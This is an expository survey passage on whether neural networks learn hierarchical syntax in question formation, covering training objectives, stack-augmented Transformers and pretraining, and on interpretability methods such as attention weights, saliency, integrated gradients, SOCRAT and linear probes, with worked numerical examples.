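Murty and colleagues' models differed from Petty and Frank's in what they had to predict as well as in training length. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the two. Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait . QUEST", which has 11 tokens, and its question, which has 10. A language model's loss covers all 21 tokens:

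$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

The usual sequence-to-sequence loss covers only the question, so its sum starts at $i = 12$. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only the models trained on language modelling did well on all five tasks, and they averaged about 75% on the withheld English questions. The sequence-to-sequence models did much worse on these questions even though they also trained for 300,000 steps, so early stopping can't fully explain Petty and Frank's result. Changing the depth, width or number of heads did not close the gap.

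The cleanest comparison used the same decoder for both objectives but left the input tokens out of the loss for one of them. The best model trained this way had 12 layers and averaged 60%, with perfect scores for three of its five seeds. Predicting the input evidently makes a model more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but it isn't necessary.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained a two-layer GRU on question formation, and it generalized hierarchically as a language model but not as a sequence-to-sequence model. This is direct evidence against the need for a tree-structured architecture, since a sequential GRU without attention had scored 0.01 in McCoy and colleagues' experiments. But the measure is again first-word accuracy.

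The objective probably matters because it changes what a model can learn from the same sentences. After "the walruses that the newt does confuse", a language model has to predict "do", which agrees with "walruses" rather than the nearer noun "newt". A sequence-to-sequence model receives this "do" as part of its input and can often copy it. So although the training questions fit both rules, the statements contain evidence about phrase structure, and language modelling forces the model to use it. If so, the improvement is better described as an effect of data and objective than as a bias of the Transformer.

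### Why the hierarchical rule can be simpler

Moving the first auxiliary sounds simpler than finding the main one, but a language model has to account for whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars for a small agreement task, in which the model completes "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". They scored each grammar $G$ by its probability given the data $D$:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G)$$

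The term $p(D \mid G)$ measures how well the grammar fits the data. The prior, $p(G)$, is higher for simpler grammars, and each additional phrase symbol halves one of its factors. One training set had 120 sentence patterns and another had 12. The table gives logarithms, so higher (less negative) is better:

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
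| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorized patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar is preferred because it needs only 38 rules, while the linear one needs 63. With 12 patterns, the grammar that allows any order is preferred because there is too little structure to justify a more complex one. Consistent with this, transformers trained on sentences from the larger set chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100% of the time, while those trained on the smaller set showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules.

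The match is encouraging, but it rests on two data sets and grammars that the researchers wrote mostly by hand. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) object in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that simplicity also does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears late in training or why models learn it with only some random seeds.

### Two rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues' pruning experiments help explain the delay. They switched off selected attention heads in a question-formation model after 15,000 training steps, when it got 30% of the withheld questions right, without changing any weights. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100% on the withheld questions. Removing a different set left a subnetwork that scored 0% on them but 100% on ordinary questions, as MOVE-FIRST would. The same search found neither kind of subnetwork in networks with random weights, so the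 search itself had not created the rules.

The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. During structural grokking, influence may therefore shift gradually between two existing subnetworks, rather than the model discovering a rule late in training.

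When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. This suggests that ambiguous data sustains both rules. But this explanation doesn't cover models with one attention head per layer, where they found neither subnetwork on average, although those models still got about 70% of the withheld questions right.

### Which sentences decide the rule

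Qin and colleagues kept the architecture and the language-modelling objective fixed and changed the sentences. They focused on the statements that the model only has to repeat. In "the yaks who don't sleep do see my newt", a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, which linguists call center embedding. In "the yaks do see my newt who does sleep", the extra clause comes at the end, and the sentence is right-branching. Qin and colleagues kept the ambiguous questions in every training set and trained 50 seeds on each mixture:

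| Statements in the training data | Rule on the withheld questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | Never hierarchical |
| Only right-branching | Neither rule, about 25% correct |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Linear, 0% correct |
| Only center-embedded | Mostly hierarchical |

With four auxiliaries to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model that has never seen a relative clause on a subject apparently has no rule for such sentences. A few center-embedded statements make these sentences familiar enough for the model to apply the linear rule, while many make it favor the hierarchical rule. In the tense task, models trained from most seeds learned the hierarchical rule when about half the sentences were center-embedded.

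These results are evidence that the training data affects which rule a model prefers, because the same Transformer learns either rule depending on which statements it sees. They also affect the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since a learner might infer how to form questions from statements with embedded clauses, without hearing any decisive questions. Legate and Yang counted decisive questions, so their figures don't measure how much of this indirect evidence children hear. The networks, though, needed it in far more than 1% of the statements.

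Mixed data also help explain why random seeds disagree. To see how stable each run was, Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the withheld questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes. In every mixture, the runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between the rules. All the runs had stable, perfect accuracy on ordinary questions. An average of 75% over five seeds, as in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, can therefore combine models that follow different rules, and may not match the accuracy of any one of them.

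The variety of syntax trees mattered separately from the share of center-embedded sentences. When these statements had fewer than 5 different trees, the models memorized the patterns, applying the hierarchical rule to familiar structures but guessing on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 trees, and the models reliably learned the general rule with at least 50. This result resembles the contrast between 12 and 120 sentence patterns in Ahuja and colleagues' agreement task.

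### Pretraining on ordinary text

Most Transformers in practical use learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they train on a specific task. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) applied the syntactic tests to such pretrained encoder-decoder models and found that they had a hierarchical bias, which the architecture alone did not produce. In one task, the models turn active sentences into passive ones. In "her yak by her zebras amused her newt", the hierarchical rule moves "her newt" to the front, while the linear rule moves "her zebras", the second noun phrase. The pretrained models T5 and BART moved the correct noun 100% of the time.

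Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked how much text this takes. They pretrained a T5-style model with eight encoder and eight decoder layers on different collections, then trained it on the ambiguous questions:

| Pretraining text | Words | Main auxiliary first in withheld questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | 5 million | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 0.46 |
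| Wikipedia | 100 million | 0.27 |
| Web text | 100 million | 0.67 |
| Web text plus speech to children | 105 million | 0.60 |

Simple language seems to teach models to prefer hierarchical rules much more efficiently, possibly because the same words recur in many short, clear sentences. But Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration only once and repeated only the later training on questions, so small differences between collections may be due to chance. The score for Wikipedia also fell when they used ten times as much text. The advantage of speech to children over Wikipedia is more convincing because it appeared in all the model sizes they tried.

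Mueller and Linzen's result shows that pretraining can supply a preference for hierarchical rules that sequence-to-sequence training on their 100,000 artificial examples alone does not. It doesn't show that speech to children, which Yedetore and colleagues also used, is enough to learn English questions, because the pretrained models were then trained on those examples. Large collections of text may also contain decisive questions, like those Pullum and Scholz found in a newspaper, so pretraining may have included direct evidence for the hierarchical rule.

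Architecture still made a difference. Mueller and Linzen compared versions of a model that others had pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, some with fewer layers and some with narrower ones. For the same change in the number of parameters, depth affected accuracy about three to five times as much as width. Murty and colleagues found that very deep models did badly, but they trained theirs on only 100,000 artificial examples, and a deep network may need more varied text to benefit from its extra layers. Even with pretraining on speech to children, going from 8 to 16 layers did not help (0.73 against 0.70).

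### A stack instead of a parse tree

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) tested networks that had a stack, a form of memory suited to nested clauses, but were not given parses. A stack is a list where items are added and removed only at the top. A program could push a subject onto the stack when a relative clause begins, then pop it off when the clause ends to find out which verb form to use.

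Ordinary stacks don't work with gradient descent, because an action either happens or doesn't. A differentiable stack performs each action partially. At every step the network computes three weights that add up to 1, for push (add a new item), no-op (change nothing) and pop (remove the top item). It works out the result of each action and averages them:

$$V_t = a^{\text{push}}\,\text{push}(V_{t-1}, v_t) + a^{\text{no-op}}\,V_{t-1} + a^{\text{pop}}\,\text{pop}(V_{t-1})$$

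Here $V_t$ is the stack and $v_t$ is the new item. The items are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the stack holds 0.8 above 0.4 and the new item is 0.2:

| Action | Weight | Top | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No-op | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pop | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

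The network reads the top value, 0.42. A slight change in any weight changes this value slightly, so backpropagation can train the network when to push and pop. DuSell and Cotterell call this a superposition stack. They also tried a nondeterministic stack, where the actions can depend on what is on top. It tracks all possible sequences of actions, weighted by the plausibility the network assigns to them, so the network can keep several analyses of a sentence available as it reads.

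They replaced the attention in one or two of a Transformer's five layers with a stack. All the models had about 200,000 parameters and trained as language models on the original question data. These are averages over five runs on the withheld questions:

| Transformer | Whole question follows MOVE-MAIN | Whole question follows MOVE-FIRST | First word follows MOVE-MAIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stack | 0.5% | 11% | 65% |
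| One superposition stack | 4% | 20% | 33% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16% | 22% | 70% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 32% | 2% | 73% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19% | 7% | 86% |

Earlier models without parses typically got about 0% of the whole questions right, so 32% is a clear advance. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 69% that McCoy and colleagues' tree-based model reached with correct parses, because earlier studies checked each model's most probable words, while DuSell and Cotterell averaged the probability of the entire correct question. A model that gives each of eight correct tokens a probability of 0.87 scores only 33% on this measure, although greedy search would produce the right question every time.

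The Transformer without a stack put the main auxiliary first 65% of the time, but it almost never completed the question according to MOVE-MAIN. Petty and Frank's Transformers almost never put the main auxiliary first. Both studies used early stopping, so the language-modelling objective most likely explains this difference. On German questions, even the best stack model got less than 1% of whole questions right, although it always chose the right first word.

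The stacks did not produce a hierarchical preference on every task. On a version of the tense task, the best model followed the hierarchical rule 42% of the time and the linear rule 52%. Results varied widely between runs, with an average of 32% and a standard deviation of 19 points. Recurrent networks with stacks failed to learn even the ordinary questions.

Still, the gain on English questions is good evidence that architecture matters, because the data, objective and model size stayed the same. It supports a weaker version of McCoy and colleagues' claim, that a built-in way to handle nesting helps even when the model isn't given the correct trees. DuSell and Cotterell did not remove from the training data the center-embedded statements that Qin and colleagues found essential for an ordinary Transformer, so it is unknown whether a stack could make up for their absence.

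## Which input words drive an output word: attention weights and attribution

The question-formation experiments show which rule a model follows over thousands of sentences, but not which words in a particular sentence led it to a particular output word. To find out, researchers compute attributions, which score how much each input word contributed to an output word. The scores can come from attention weights, derivatives, or changes to the input, and these methods often disagree.

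### Attention weights as word alignments

A model with attention computes a weight for every source position at each output word, so it seems to provide an attribution without extra computation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as grids, with the English source on one side and the French translation on the other. Most of the large weights lay on the diagonal, because the two languages have similar word order. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights moved ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then back one word at a time. For the "l'" in "l'homme", the model put weight on both "the" and "man". The weight on "man" makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the next word.

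Bahdanau and colleagues showed only four such grids. Koehn and Knowles later checked six translation models against fast-align, a program that learns from translated texts which words correspond. They counted how often the source word with the most attention was also the one fast-align chose. The two matched between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time in five translation directions, but only 14.9% of the time from German to English. In one German example, all the weights seemed to be off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

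An attention weight applies to the encoder's state at a position, not to the word itself. In these models each state also contains information about the rest of the sentence, so the decoder may be able to get what it needs about a word from a neighboring state. Fast-align is also an imperfect standard for explanations, because translating a verb, for example, may also require the subject and object. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) presents evidence that attention differs from word alignment because the model also attends to context words that influence the translation.

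### Different attention weights with the same prediction

Comparing attention with word alignments tests whether the weights look right to people. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) instead asked whether the weights explain the model's predictions. They mostly used LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then classify it, for example as a positive or negative film review. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

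They first ranked the words in each text by attention and by derivatives, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both tasks with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights while keeping the encoder's states and the output layer fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many other texts gave similar results. One exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

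Changing the attention weights can leave a model's output almost unchanged. Suppose the model's score is an average of one number per word, weighted by attention. If the encoder has spread a negative verdict over three states, the numbers might be −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9, and any attention weights will give a score of about −2. If the encoder treats words separately, the numbers might be −6, 0 and 0, and the score then depends entirely on the first weight.

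Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had broken that connection by shuffling the weights, or having a program search for new ones, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, called an adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, its loss was

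$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training rewards different attention. On all four datasets, they found adversaries with clearly different attention and about the same accuracy as the original. The differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

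They also gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. (These are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.)

| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and Wallace, replaced weights | Encoder states and output layer | Attention weights, separately for each text | Often almost the same prediction |
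| Wiegreffe and Pinter, adversary | Predictions to imitate | All parameters, trained together for all texts | Similar accuracy with different attention |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, simple network | Attention weights from a trained model | The rest of the network | Original weights usually more useful than the adversary's |

The last test shows that trained attention identifies words useful for the task. It doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on those words, because the LSTM's states had already mixed information from the whole text. The adversary is stronger evidence on that point and supports Jain and Wallace's warning against treating one attention map as the only explanation.

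Neither study tested sequence-to-sequence models, where alternative weights may be harder to find. The film reviews in these experiments averaged 179 tokens, so a model could combine the weights on those tokens in many ways to produce one number. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A translation model must choose among thousands of tokens at every step, which probably also leaves less freedom to vary its attention weights.

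### Attention to the end of a sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, compared the attention weights of a German-to-English Transformer with human word alignments for 508 sentence pairs. In the layer whose attention best matched these alignments, 60.6% of the errors occurred when most of an output word's attention was on the source's final punctuation mark or end-of-sentence token. These tokens carry almost no information about how to translate a word such as "gentlemen".

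They found the reason in the value vectors, which the model multiplies by the attention weights and adds up. The end token's value vector was almost zero in every head. Suppose a source word has the value (2, 1) and the end token has (0, 0). With a weight of 0.9 on the source word and 0.1 on the end token, cross-attention adds (1.8, 0.9) to the decoder's vector. With the weights reversed, it adds only (0.2, 0.1), so the decoder must rely mainly on the prefix, the part of the translation it has already produced. High attention to the end token therefore means the model is using little of the source.

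This explanation fits the words where the behaviour occurred, since the model can predict "gentlemen" from "ladies and", and "by" from "begin". The model also learned this behaviour when Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained it from five random seeds, although in one run the final punctuation mark replaced the end token in this role. They concluded that attention is a good way to interpret translation models even where it fails as an alignment. That conclusion holds only if the reader also considers the value vectors, since the attention weights alone would suggest that the end token was important.

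Kobayashi and colleagues made this correction by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. According to Ferrando, the method's alignments had an error rate of 25% from German to English, close to the 21% of GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that this approach matches source words to the word the decoder has just received, not to the one it will produce next. A method can therefore align words accurately without explaining which word the model produces next.

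### Saliency and integrated gradients

Derivatives measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly, and they work for models without attention. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, define the saliency of one number $e$ in a word's vector as

$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial e}\right|$$

where $S$ is the model's score for the output. Averaging over the numbers in the vector gives one score for the word.

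In an LSTM encoder and decoder trained to reproduce English sentences, saliency was high around "hate" in the input when the model produced "hate". The input mattered less as the output grew longer. When the model produced "boring", the earlier output words "plot" and "is" had more saliency than "boring" in the input.

Li and colleagues also found a clear failure of saliency in a simple recurrent network that classified sentences as positive or negative. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", all the saliency was on the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have been decisive despite its low saliency.

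Saliency can miss an important word if the model has more evidence than it needs. Suppose a model translates the French "deux chats" ("two cats"), and either word is enough to show that the English noun should be plural. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the evidence from "deux" and "chats", both equal to 1, and let the score for "cats" over "cat" be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

Reducing either number slightly leaves the score at 1, so both words have zero saliency.

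Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline is supposed to represent an input without information. The attribution for input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\,da$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(a, a)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2a)$. Each derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each word gets 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

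| Method | "deux" | "chats" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score when the word is left out | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on the baseline, as the last row shows. In a real model each word is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and a common baseline is a vector of zeros. Neither the zero vector nor most points along the path match any word's vector, so the average includes derivatives for inputs that never occurred in training.

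### An attribution for every output word

A classifier makes one prediction, so explaining it takes one score per input word. A translation model predicts each output word from the source and the prefix (the output words already generated), so each output word needs its own set of scores for both. With five source words and five output words, there are 25 scores for the source and 10 for the prefixes.

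Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, present a software library that computes such tables with several methods, including attention, saliency and integrated gradients. In one of their examples, a model translates "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly turns "her" into "his" ("zijn"). They multiplied each derivative by its input to get these scores for "zijn":

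| Source word | Score | Prefix word | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.03 | De | 0.06 |
| teacher | 0.03 | leraar | 0.13 |
| loses | 0.07 | verliest | 0.18 |
| her | 0.21 | | |
| job | 0.10 | | |

The English word "teacher" has little influence here, but "leraar" ("male teacher") has more. An analyst who looked only at the source would have missed this. The table suggests that the model first produced a masculine noun and then made the pronoun agree with it. When Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability at "haar" ("her") was 0.20 higher.

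"Her", the word the model translated wrongly, has the highest score. All these scores are positive, so they don't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely. A contrastive attribution is more informative in such cases because it explains the difference between the probabilities of two candidates, such as "zijn" and "haar".

The choice of attribution method can also change the conclusion, for example about how a model treats gender stereotypes. Sarti and colleagues used a model to translate Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun and one of 49 occupations into English, and it chose "she" only five times. They then tested whether the occupation had a higher attribution when its workforce was more unequal by gender. For the same translations, the correlation was 0.25 with plain derivatives and 0.22 with derivatives multiplied by the input, both statistically significant, but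 only 0.09 and not significant with integrated gradients.

### SOCRAT: varying the input and observing the output

Some systems don't give users access to their weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) introduced SOCRAT, a method that needs only the system's outputs, in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. They also used it on a human translator.

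SOCRAT first creates variations of the input with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, adds random noise, and turns the noisy vector back into a sentence. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the variations included "Students said they looked around to his class" and "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". The system then translates all the variations (100 in the translation experiments).

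Next, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression for each word $y_j$ of the original output:

$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th original input word is still present and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_{ij}$ estimates how strongly that word affects the output word. Suppose a reply word has a coefficient of 2 for "what", 0.1 for "matter", and 0 for every other input word. Its estimated probability is 0.89 when both words are present, 0.88 without "matter", and 0.52 without "what". SOCRAT also estimates the uncertainty of each coefficient, which is large when a word rarely changed.

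The coefficients form a graph that links every input word to every output word, which is too dense to read for a long sentence. SOCRAT therefore divides the words into groups so that the links it has to cut between groups are as weak as possible. Suppose that in translating "black cats" as "chats noirs", the links have these strengths:

| | chats | noirs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black | 0.2 | 1.8 |
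| cats | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Grouping "black" with "noirs" and "cats" with "chats" cuts links totaling 0.6, while the opposite grouping would cut links totaling 3.8. The method also allows for some links being stronger than estimated.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SOCRAT on a model with a flaw they had created. They put "However" at the start of about 6,000 English sentences whose French translations used the informal "tu", and mixed these with a million pairs whose English side had no "however". The trained model used "tu" when it translated "However, you might think this is good". SOCRAT found a strong link between "however" and "tu", and removing "however" made the model switch to the formal register. This is better evidence that SOCRAT works than agreement with human alignments, because the researchers knew the cause in advance.

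They also built a deliberately mediocre dialogue system from about 14 million pairs of film lines. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but a few seemed to respond to the message. When asked "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", it replied "I don't know". SOCRAT found that only "What" and "you" had much effect on the reply, and the attention weights showed the same pattern. The system had probably memorized a connection between question words and common answers. Someone who saw only this exchange might have thought the system understood the question.

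SOCRAT's links can still be misleading. If two input words tend to disappear together in the variations, the regression can't easily separate their effects. Stronger variations can also produce nonsense, such as "Students said attended navigate to work as deep", which the system may process differently from normal sentences. SOCRAT's links also include effects that pass through earlier output words, whereas Inseq holds those words fixed when it scores "zijn", so the two methods can give different results.

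### Source, prefix and hallucinated translations

A model that hallucinates may be continuing its own text instead of translating the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measure how much each contributes by adding small random noise to the source vectors while leaving the prefix unchanged, and then doing the reverse. The source's contribution to an output word $y_t$ is the variance of that word's probability over $N$ noisy copies of the source:

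$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(P_n - \bar P\big)^2$$

where $P_n$ is the probability with the $n$-th copy and $\bar P$ is the average. If four noisy copies of the source give 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the source's contribution is 0.005. If noise in the prefix gives 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62, the prefix's contribution is only 0.0002, so the source matters much more here.

One study added noise to the vectors of the source and the prefix (the output so far) to measure how much a model relied on each. It found that the model relied almost entirely on the source for the first piece of the name "Burtone", and also used the earlier pieces to produce the rest. Because the noise was only about 1% of each vector's length, this measure can have the same problem as saliency. If the source and the prefix each provide ample evidence for a word, both measured contributions may be close to zero.

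Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. Ferrando describes how this method treats the model's output value as a total amount of relevance and passes it back through the layers to the inputs. In a simple version, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the first input gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.3. Because the total stays the same, researchers can read the result as how much of a prediction comes from the source and how much from the prefix, the output words generated so far. Ferrando and colleagues later developed ALTI+, which estimates how much each token contributes to the vectors in each layer and combines these estimates across layers.

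These shares could be used to detect hallucinations by flagging translations to which the source contributed unusually little. Sarti and colleagues cite several studies that used attribution scores for this purpose, including work by Dale and colleagues. This approach doesn't need a second model to compare the meaning of the source and the translation, and it is suited to catching translations unrelated to the source.

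Source contribution is less useful for detecting small additions. The model can correctly predict "gentlemen" from "ladies and", so a low source contribution to one word is often harmless. The unrequested "North Korea" in the Dutch translation described earlier may also have depended heavily on the source, through the words "nuclear and ballistic missile program", as may the Dinka and Kanuri translations in which the model invented a text around one source word. A high source contribution means that the source affected the output, but the translation may still be wrong.

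### Checking whether an attribution is faithful

Recent evidence on large language models gives another reason for caution about attention, because attention weights can be nearly the same when a model follows an instruction and when it doesn't. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a model is told not to use a particular word, which it sometimes uses anyway. In the cases with the strongest pressure to use the word, "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention in both failures and successes. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

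Average attention to the instruction therefore can't explain why the model obeyed in one case and not in another. But each average covers all the heads in a layer, so a few important heads could differ without changing it much. The experiment also compares attention with outcomes without altering the attention, so it can't show whether any part of the pattern affects the result.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses to be tested by intervening. By their account, removing the parts of a network that a faithful explanation ranks as important should damage the model's performance, while removing the unimportant parts should make little difference. Researchers can run the same checks on input words, keeping the prefix fixed to measure the direct effect on an output word.

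Kadem and Zheng note that these checks become ambiguous when two parts have the same effect. In the "deux chats" example, removing either word alone leaves the score at 1, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher could try every combination of words, but a 20-word sentence has more than a million.

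## Reading linguistic properties from hidden states with trained classifiers

Attribution scores connect an output word to input words, but they don't show which properties of the input a model represents. A translation model may represent "walk" as a noun in "a long walk" and as a verb in "we walk". To look for such properties, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. With probes, McCoy and colleagues found that networks which moved the first auxiliary still had information about which auxiliary was the main one.

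### How to train and test a probe

A researcher freezes the weights of a trained model. She runs sentences through it, saves the hidden state for each word, and pairs each state with a label, such as the word's part of speech in an annotated corpus. She then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on sentences left out of its training data.

The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(y_i \mid h_i) = \text{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

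Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for the $i$-th word, $y_i$ is its label, $A$ has one row of weights for each possible label, and $b$ has one constant for each. Suppose the state is (1, 0.5), the row for "noun" is (2, −1), the row for "verb" is (−1, 3), and the constants are zero. The scores are then 1.5 for noun and 0.5 for verb, and softmax gives "noun" a probability of 0.73. Many studies instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has one or two layers of neurons between the state and the scores and can learn more complicated patterns.

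A probe's accuracy means little without baselines. In English, tagging each word with its most frequent part of speech is correct about 92% of the time. Researchers also run probes on networks with random weights to see how much of the accuracy depends on training.

### Word structure in translation models

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether an encoder learns the grammar of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate. They probed for properties of single words, such as part of speech and the smallest phrase around the word, and of whole sentences, such as tense and voice. According to Belinkov (2018), in *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, their main finding was that the lower layers of English encoders captured local properties better than global ones.

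Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied languages whose words change form more than English words do. They trained attention-based models with two-layer LSTM encoders and decoders on translated TED talks. Their probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, usually of 500 neurons.

Some of the models had one learned vector per word, while others built each word's vector from its letters. On hand-annotated Arabic text, the probe got 80.3% of the part-of-speech tags right with the word-based encoder and 93.7% with the letter-based one. For German, the figures were 87.7% and 94.6%. In another Arabic encoder, using letters raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that had not appeared in training. Arabic marks "the" with the prefix "Al-" and many plurals with a suffix, so the letters of an unfamiliar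 word often reveal its tag.

Classifiers predicted part of speech better from first-layer states than from second-layer states, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent word meaning.

The target language also affected the encoder's states. Classifiers predicted Arabic word structure more accurately from those states when the model translated into English than into German or Hebrew, although English has the simplest word structure of the three. This may be because the model translated best into English. But good output alone is not enough to produce informative states, since a model that only had to reproduce its Arabic input did so almost perfectly, and its states were worse for predicting tags than those of the translation models. Belinkov later found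 that the effect of the target language shrinks when models train on more data.

Removing attention had very different effects on the encoder and the decoder. In this comparison an automatic tagger supplied the Arabic tags:

| States used by the probe | With attention | Without attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder, Arabic to English | 89.6% | 74.1% |
| Decoder, English to Arabic | 86.7% | 85.5% |

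This is probably because training with attention pushes the encoder to keep information about each word in that word's own state, whereas without attention only the final state has to be useful. The models without attention also translated much worse, with BLEU scores less than half as high. Their lower overall quality may explain part of the encoder's drop in accuracy, but it can't explain why the decoder's accuracy barely changed.

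In these experiments, the decoder's states were somewhat less informative about word structure. Belinkov therefore trained models to learn translation together with Arabic, German or Czech word structure, and reports that this improved the translations.

### Meaning and syntax in higher layers

To test the idea that higher layers represent meaning, Belinkov used semantic tags, which make distinctions that part-of-speech tags miss. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "herself" is reflexive, and a Spanish translation uses "se". In "Sarah herself bought a book", it adds emphasis, and the Spanish word is "misma". Both uses have the same part of speech but different semantic tags. He trained four-layer models on two million sentences from United Nations documents, translating from English into five languages, and compared the probes with simpler methods and with a model trained directly on tagging:

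| Method | Part of speech | Semantic tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Word vectors trained without translation | 87.1% | 81.1% |
| Translation encoder, layer 1 | 92.0% | 87.8% |
| Translation encoder, layer 4 | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Encoder-decoder trained to output tags | 95.6% | 91.4% |

The part-of-speech result is less impressive than it looks on its own, because the encoder's states did no better than the lookup table in the first row. On semantic tags they did about 6 points better, which is evidence that the states reflect context. Layer 4's advantage over layer 1 is statistically significant for four of the five target languages, but it is only 0.4 points, so it gives only modest support to the idea that meaning is in the higher layers.

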